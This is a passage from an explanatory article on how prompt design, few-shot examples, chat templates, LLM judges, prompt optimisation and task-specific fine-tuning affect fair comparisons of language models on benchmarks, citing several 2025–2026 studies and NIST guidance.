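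The retrieved examples came from problems that the model had sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Such problems tend to be hard, so their solutions were much longer than those in the random examples. The researchers attribute the harm to the length of the prompt and the distraction from the problem at hand. When they gradually lengthened the prompt in a further test, the model's accuracy rose at first, then fell below its score with no examples.

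### Why identical text is not an identical condition

Two models can receive different tokens from identical examples because each splits text in its own way. Han and colleagues found that a text in Lao needs almost 7 times as many tokens as in English with GPT-5's tokenizer, and 2.3 times as many with Gemini 3 Pro's. The same three Lao examples would therefore use about three times as many tokens in GPT-5's prompt as in Gemini's.

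Prompt length matters because models differ in how much text they accept and how well they process it. In the money laundering test, the service running Qwen3.5-27B rejected some requests because the prompt and the space reserved for the answer together exceeded 128,000 tokens. The scoring program counted every missing answer as "harmless". With examples, the model flagged 54.5% of illicit transfers, a figure that is low partly because of a service setting. Prompts well under a service's limit can also cause problems. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 often wrote nonsense when given very long inputs.

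Every model family also has its own *chat template*, the fixed pattern of markers that marks where a user's message ends and an instruction-tuned model's reply begins. A tester can put all the examples in one user message, above the real question, or present them as an earlier conversation, with each example question as a user's message and each solution as the model's reply. The second layout makes the solutions look like the model's own past answers, and a model trained on long conversations may be more likely to continue in the same manner.

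When examples are laid out as a conversation, some reasoning models' templates delete the working from earlier replies to save space. A worked example can then reach the model as a bare answer, the kind of example that Han and colleagues suspect of suppressing reasoning. Base models usually don't need a template, and some do worse with one, so a comparison of a base model with a chat model can't give both strictly the same input.

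The effect of examples also depends on a model's training data. A model trained on thousands of prompts in a certain layout will recognise that layout immediately. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) found that accuracy peaked with one worked example and then declined. The paper attributes the decline to each added example making the prompt less like the model's training data. In support of this, the decline disappeared on tasks where the test and training sequences were close in length. Two models with different training data could therefore react differently to the same examples for a reason unrelated to the subject of the test.

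### What a tester can check

A single run can't show how strongly each model reacts to its examples, but repeating the test with several sets can. Here is an invented comparison of two models, each tested with the same five sets:

| Example set | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 74 | 4 |
| 2 | 76 | 75 | 1 |
| 3 | 71 | 74 | −3 |
| 4 | 79 | 74 | 5 |
| 5 | 72 | 74 | −2 |

A tester who used only the first set would report a clear win for model A. Over all five sets, A's average lead is one point, with a standard error of about 1.6, which is not good evidence that A is better. The table also shows that A depends on its examples far more than B does. Each set should have its own random order, so that the spread includes the effect of order.

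Testing with more sets of examples makes the average more precise, but it can't show whether a model does badly with examples of any kind. To find that out, the tester has to vary the number of examples and include zero. A model that leads with zero, one and five examples has a fairly safe lead. If the order changes with the number of examples, as it did for the two Llama models, that change is the most important result, and a single ranking would hide it.

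Three other figures from the tester's existing outputs can help find the cause. The share of unreadable outputs shows whether parsing is the problem. The average output length shows whether the examples have cut the reasoning short. The number of times the model gives each label shows whether it favours the last or most common label in the examples.

Another check is to compare the ranking with one from a different test of the same ability. *SemBench* (Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues, 2026) did this for 12 open models that defined English words with several meanings. With five shared examples, the ranking agreed closely with the one from an established test of word meanings, with a rank correlation of up to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without examples, the agreement was somewhat weaker, mainly in the version of the test where a model first had to write a sentence and then define the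 word in it. Shared examples seem to have made the ranking more trustworthy here. But the established test also used five examples, so the rankings may agree partly because models that make good use of examples scored higher on both tests.

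## What else can make a comparison fair?

Solved examples are only one way to reduce the points a model loses to misunderstandings and format errors. A tester can also score answers more tolerantly, give each model a prompt that suits it, average over many prompts, or train every model on the task before the test. In the product formula, tolerant scoring affects only the last factor, the chance that the scoring program accepts a correct answer. A better prompt can raise that chance and also help the model understand the task. Training can change all three factors, including the one the test is supposed to measure.

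### Better scoring

An *LLM judge* is a language model that reads a question, the correct answer and the tested model's output, and decides whether the output means the same as the correct answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a judge reduces the effect of prompt wording. They used GPT-4o to write 12 prompt templates with different instructions, option labels and ways of asking for an answer. They then ran seven instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

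On the harder ARC questions, conventional scoring gave Gemma 2 9B anything from 25% to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, and with the judge it fell to 0.5. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points with the judge. Twelve scores with that range can't have so small a standard deviation, so it is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

To see whether the ranking of the models also became steadier, Hua and colleagues compared the rankings from every pair of templates using Spearman's rank correlation,

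$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

where K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under the two templates. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed ones give −1. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. These are the averages over all pairs of templates:

| Benchmark | Models compared | Conventional scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder questions | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
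| OpenbookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first three rows make the judge's contribution look larger than it was. On multiple-choice questions, the conventional method was log-likelihood scoring, in which the model writes nothing, while the judge scored written answers, so the model's task changed along with the scoring method. Gemma's lowest score of 25% is what guessing would give, so at least one template seems to have made its label probabilities useless. An ordinary parser for written answers might have fixed that as well as the judge did. On MATH, both methods scored written answers, and careful rules that recognised equivalent formulas did as well as the judge.

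Even with the judge, the ranking on GPQA Diamond was unstable. People also checked Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 86% of the ARC questions, but on only 52% of the GPQA Diamond questions. Rewording the prompt therefore changed whether it was right on nearly half of the GPQA Diamond questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to prompts is largely an artifact of scoring, but their evidence supports this better for average scores than for individual answers.

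Judges make mistakes too. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge changed the open models' ARC scores by no more than 0.2 points, but comparing an answer with a known correct one is about the easiest task for a judge. When Gemini judged its own answers, its score varied more between templates than when GPT-4o-mini judged them (a standard deviation of 2.0 points versus 0.5). Using a judge also adds a model call for every answer, and its scores don't show format errors, which matter to some readers, such as developers whose software needs valid JSON.

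No scoring method can correct for a model misreading the task, because a judge will correctly reject an answer to a different question. A judge also cannot recover reasoning that a token limit cut off. Fixing these problems requires changing the prompt or the settings.

Models also remain somewhat sensitive to prompts when scoring is not the problem. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, converted all outputs to standard labels before comparing them, so that "1" and "A" counted as the same answer if they meant the same option. They measured how often a model gave its most common answer to a question across variants of the prompt. On questions with fixed answers, the average was 94% when the prompt was paraphrased and 87% when its layout changed.

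Kamal and colleagues report only 48.5% consistency when the options changed places, but this figure is doubtful. A model gives its most common answer at least as often as the right one, so its average consistency can't be lower than its average accuracy. For the figure to be correct, the models would have had to get more than half of the questions wrong. Some of those questions came from ARC, on which the open models in Hua and colleagues' tests scored 83% to 90%. Kamal and colleagues may have compared the letters the models chose without checking which option each letter stood for after the move.

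### A prompt suited to each model

If a prompt suits one model better than another, the tester could give each model the prompt that works best for it. For multiple-choice questions, one of the main choices is between letters and the cloze format. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, compared the two on 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families. These are average zero-shot accuracies for four of their eight benchmarks, in percent:

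| Benchmark | Letters | Cloze |
|---|---|---|
| ARC, harder questions | 77.8 | 41.5 |
| MMLU | 63.6 | 40.1 |
| HellaSwag | 34.4 | 70.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3 | 78.0 |

In HellaSwag, the task is to choose the text that best continues a passage, which is close to what a model does in training. Many ARC and MMLU questions make sense only when the options are shown. On each benchmark, nearly all the models scored higher with the same format, so the better format depended mostly on the task. Adding up to ten solved examples reduced the disadvantage of the worse format but often didn't remove it. For models like these, a tester could pick one format per benchmark and use it for every model. Weaker models may still need the cloze format on ARC, as the weakest ones in Gu and colleagues' tests did.

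Lee and colleagues go further and train a small classifier to choose the format for each question. This raises scores, but the classifier's input includes which option is correct. Suppose a model scores 60% in each of two formats, and its successes in them are independent. It then succeeds in at least one format on 1 − 0.4² = 84% of the questions, so a classifier that always picked a format that worked, when one did, would raise its score from 60% to 84%. The actual classifier is far less accurate than that, but a fair method shouldn't use the correct answer to choose the format.

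*Prompt optimisation* is a more general method. A program tries many instructions, and sometimes many sets of examples, and keeps whatever scores best on practice questions. *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026) did this separately for five models from 2024, on three public benchmarks and five of the software company SAP's own tasks. It compared the models' rankings under the original and optimised instructions using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. Tau averaged only 0.23, so roughly four in ten pairs switched. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters overtook one with 123 billion and three closed models.

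The size of that effect is uncertain. Sadjoli and colleagues ran each optimisation only once, so a second run could have produced a different ranking, and some models got worse after optimisation. Five models make only ten pairs, so each pair that switches order lowers tau by 0.2. The researchers also don't name the models, which makes their results hard to reproduce. Still, they argue reasonably that a company choosing a model for one application should compare models with optimised prompts, because it will probably optimise the prompt anyway.

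Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, show where the gain from better prompts came from in a larger test. They used HELM's software with six models and seven benchmarks, and scored every output the same way:

| Prompt | Average accuracy | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's instruction, no examples | 60.5% | 0 |
| Same instruction in a structured layout | 61.4% | 138 |
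| Structured layout, with reasoning before the answer | 66.2% | 164 |
| Reasoning plus optimised examples or instructions | 66.3% | about 1,800 |

Nearly all of the gain came from letting the models reason before answering, which a tester can request from every model with the same instruction. Optimising the prompts for each model added almost nothing on average and sometimes lowered scores. One optimiser reduced Llama 3.3 70B's score from 64.7% to 56.5% on MMLU-Pro, where it had only 35 questions for training and 35 for validation.

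The original prompt had put models without built-in reasoning at a disadvantage. With each model's best prompt, Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points, while o3 Mini, the only reasoning model, gained 2.3. Rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On GSM8K, GPT-4o went from 3 points behind Gemini 2.0 Flash to 6.5 points ahead, a change too large to be noise. On MMLU-Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet overtook o3 Mini by 2.2 points, but each score had a margin of error of about 3 points. These comparisons also use the highest of five scores on the same test questions, which favours lucky results.

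### Equal effort and separate questions

Adapting the prompt to each model can introduce a new unfairness, because a model can score higher when testers search harder for its prompt. Suppose two models are equally good, and the effects of different prompts on their scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the best of two prompts will score 1.1 points above the mean, and the best of 16 will score 3.5 points above it. The model with 16 tries would lead by 2.4 points only because testers tried more prompts for it. A developer has a motive to search longer for its own model's prompt than for a competitor's. Aali and colleagues warn that optimised prompts could encourage this kind of gaming unless leaderboards report how much searching each one involved.

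Giving each model the same number of tries doesn't remove every difference. Sadjoli and colleagues used GPT-4o to suggest prompt improvements for all five models, and a prompt written by one company's model may suit that company's other models best.

The prompt search also needs questions that are separate from the final test. If a tester picks the best of 16 prompts using the test questions, part of the gain comes from luck on those questions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in trying to get a model's best performance. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

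This makes the final score less precise. On MATH-500, the split would leave only 100 to 150 problems for the final test. For a model that gets 70% right, the standard error would rise from about 2 points with all 500 problems to between 3.7 and 4.6, so a real lead of five points could easily go unnoticed. According to the guidance, a very large benchmark doesn't need such a large share for tuning.

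### Averaging over many prompts

A tester can average a model's scores over many reasonable prompts instead of looking for the best one. According to Aali and colleagues, *State of What Art?*, a 2024 study by Mizrahi and colleagues, argued for this after finding that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could change both scores and rankings. In the same year, Polo and colleagues worked on estimating how a model's accuracy varies across prompts without testing every prompt on every question.

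Averaging scores over several prompts makes the comparison depend less on a lucky choice of prompt and requires no tuning. If scores vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 points, the average over 12 randomly chosen prompts has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Twelve may often be enough, because Hua and colleagues got closely matching results on ARC with 12 templates and with more than 100. But running every question with 12 prompts takes about 12 times as much computation, which matters a lot for long reasoning and less for short answers.

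An average can hide a difference that users would care about. If model A scores 80% with each of 12 prompts, and model B scores 90% with ten of them and 30% with the other two, both average 80%. Someone who can choose the wording would prefer B, but a company that can't control what its customers type would prefer A. Reporting the lowest score and the spread along with the average would show this difference. Kamal and colleagues add that a model can be steady under one kind of change and unsteady under another, so they recommend separate figures for wording, layout, labels and the order of options.

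The choice of prompts matters too. If all 12 prompts fail to list the accepted labels, their average will be more precise than a single score but just as misleading. Averaging removes luck but not a fault that all the prompts share, so it works well alongside detailed instructions. A tester can also include prompts with and without examples.

### Training every model on the task first

The most drastic option is to change the models themselves by giving each one the same training on the task before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) propose this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* because some models have had far more practice than others at the kind of task in a benchmark. They call this practice *training on the test task*. It can include exam-style questions but not the test questions themselves, and they don't consider it cheating. They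 compare it to athletes training at high altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, a practice the organisers didn't ban afterwards.

They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and compared those trained before and after November 2023. Newer models tend to use more computing power, so the researchers fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c_e is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the chance level. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing power. They then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 mathematics problems, and tested again. The gaps are in percentage points:

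| Benchmark | Gap before | Gap after equal training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, letters | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC, letters | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, letters | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The first tests on MMLU and GSM8K showed large gaps between models, even though every prompt included five solved examples. After equal training, none of the remaining gaps was statistically significant. This is among the strongest evidence that shared examples don't make up for differences in preparation.

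The gaps also depended on the format. In the cloze format, newer models had no significant advantage on MMLU, ARC or HellaSwag. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models' lead on MMLU came largely from being better at multiple-choice tests rather than knowing more. As a check, they trained only the older models on the task and compared them with copies that lacked this training. This produced artificial leads of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. The leads shrank to 0.6 when both groups received further training.

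In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks, which gave 1,464 trained models, and tested them without examples. Before this training, the rankings from two benchmarks put about 76% of model pairs in the same order on average (a Kendall's tau of 0.52). Afterwards, they put 88% in the same order (a tau of 0.76). Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

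Better agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are right, because training could also have erased real differences, such as one model's special strength in medicine. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for instance by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models, and this may have raised the agreement. Their best evidence comes from before any fine-tuning, when they measured how well base models predicted new text from Wikipedia, research papers and an online question site. The models' rankings on this measure agreed closely with their rankings after training (tau 0.78), so the training seems to have revealed a difference that already existed between the base models. For instruction-tuned models, the agreement was only 0.51.

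### Is it still the same model?

Training on 600,000 mathematics problems teaches a model more than where to put its answer. When an older model catches up with a newer one on GSM8K after such training, it may have learned mathematics that the newer model already knew. If so, the two models can become equally good with training, but the newer one was better at school mathematics beforehand. The MMLU result is less open to this objection, because the cloze scores showed no clear difference in knowledge before the training.

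Zhang and colleagues accept the distinction. They call what they measure a model's *potential*, and recommend using it to choose a model to train further. They still recommend testing a model unchanged to find out whether it is ready for use. Someone who opens a chatbot gets the model as it is, so its potential after fine-tuning matters little to them.

The result also depends on the training data. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 problems from each of four sources in turn, and its MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16% with the source. Their own method needs no separate training set. It first uses reinforcement learning on one question with a known answer, which mainly teaches the format. The model then attempts the benchmark's questions many times, and the training rewards whichever answer it gives most often. The choice of the first question changed the score by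 less than 1%. Although the method trains on the test questions, it uses only the first one's answer, and models did about equally well on a half of the benchmark that they hadn't trained on.

Limited computing power and access restrict all these methods. Zhang and colleagues tested no models larger than 14 billion parameters because of the computing power required, and many benchmarks no longer come with training data. Some companies also make it hard for outsiders to fine-tune their models. Equal training is therefore practical for comparing open base models, but it can't currently show which of the leading commercial models is best.

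### Official guidance

Governments have begun to publish advice on these choices. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests. NIST described the practices as preliminary and voluntary in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until the end of March. In August, NIST (2026) invited comments on another draft, AI 200-2, including from people who run AI evaluations or use their results.

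In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published guidance that built on the first NIST draft. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. Under the guidance, scoring criteria and judges should always be the same for every model, but whether prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the purpose of the test, because testers learn little about what a model could do from a prompt that works badly for it. For tests of practical usefulness, the guidance recommends prompts and tasks close to real use. It also recommends that testers check judges' scores against people's scores on a representative sample, record every change to a prompt and its effect, and look through failed outputs for misread instructions and format errors.

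This is sensible advice, but the shared scoring rule also has to accept correct answers in different formats, unless the tester wants to measure formatting too.

The table matches methods to four common purposes:

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable method | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How well a model serves ordinary users | Several natural prompts with clear instructions and no examples, tolerant scoring, and the spread as well as the average | What the model could do with a better prompt |
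| How well a model works inside particular software | The software's real prompt, with examples if the developer will include them, and strict format checks | Correct answers that the software can't read, unless the tester counts them separately |
| The best performance a model can reach | A prompt optimised for each model, with equal search effort and separate questions for tuning and testing | How the model does for people who don't tune their prompts |
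| What knowledge a base model holds | Letter and cloze formats with shared examples, or equal training on the task if the model is open and suitable data exist | Whether the model can use that knowledge without help, and what the training added |
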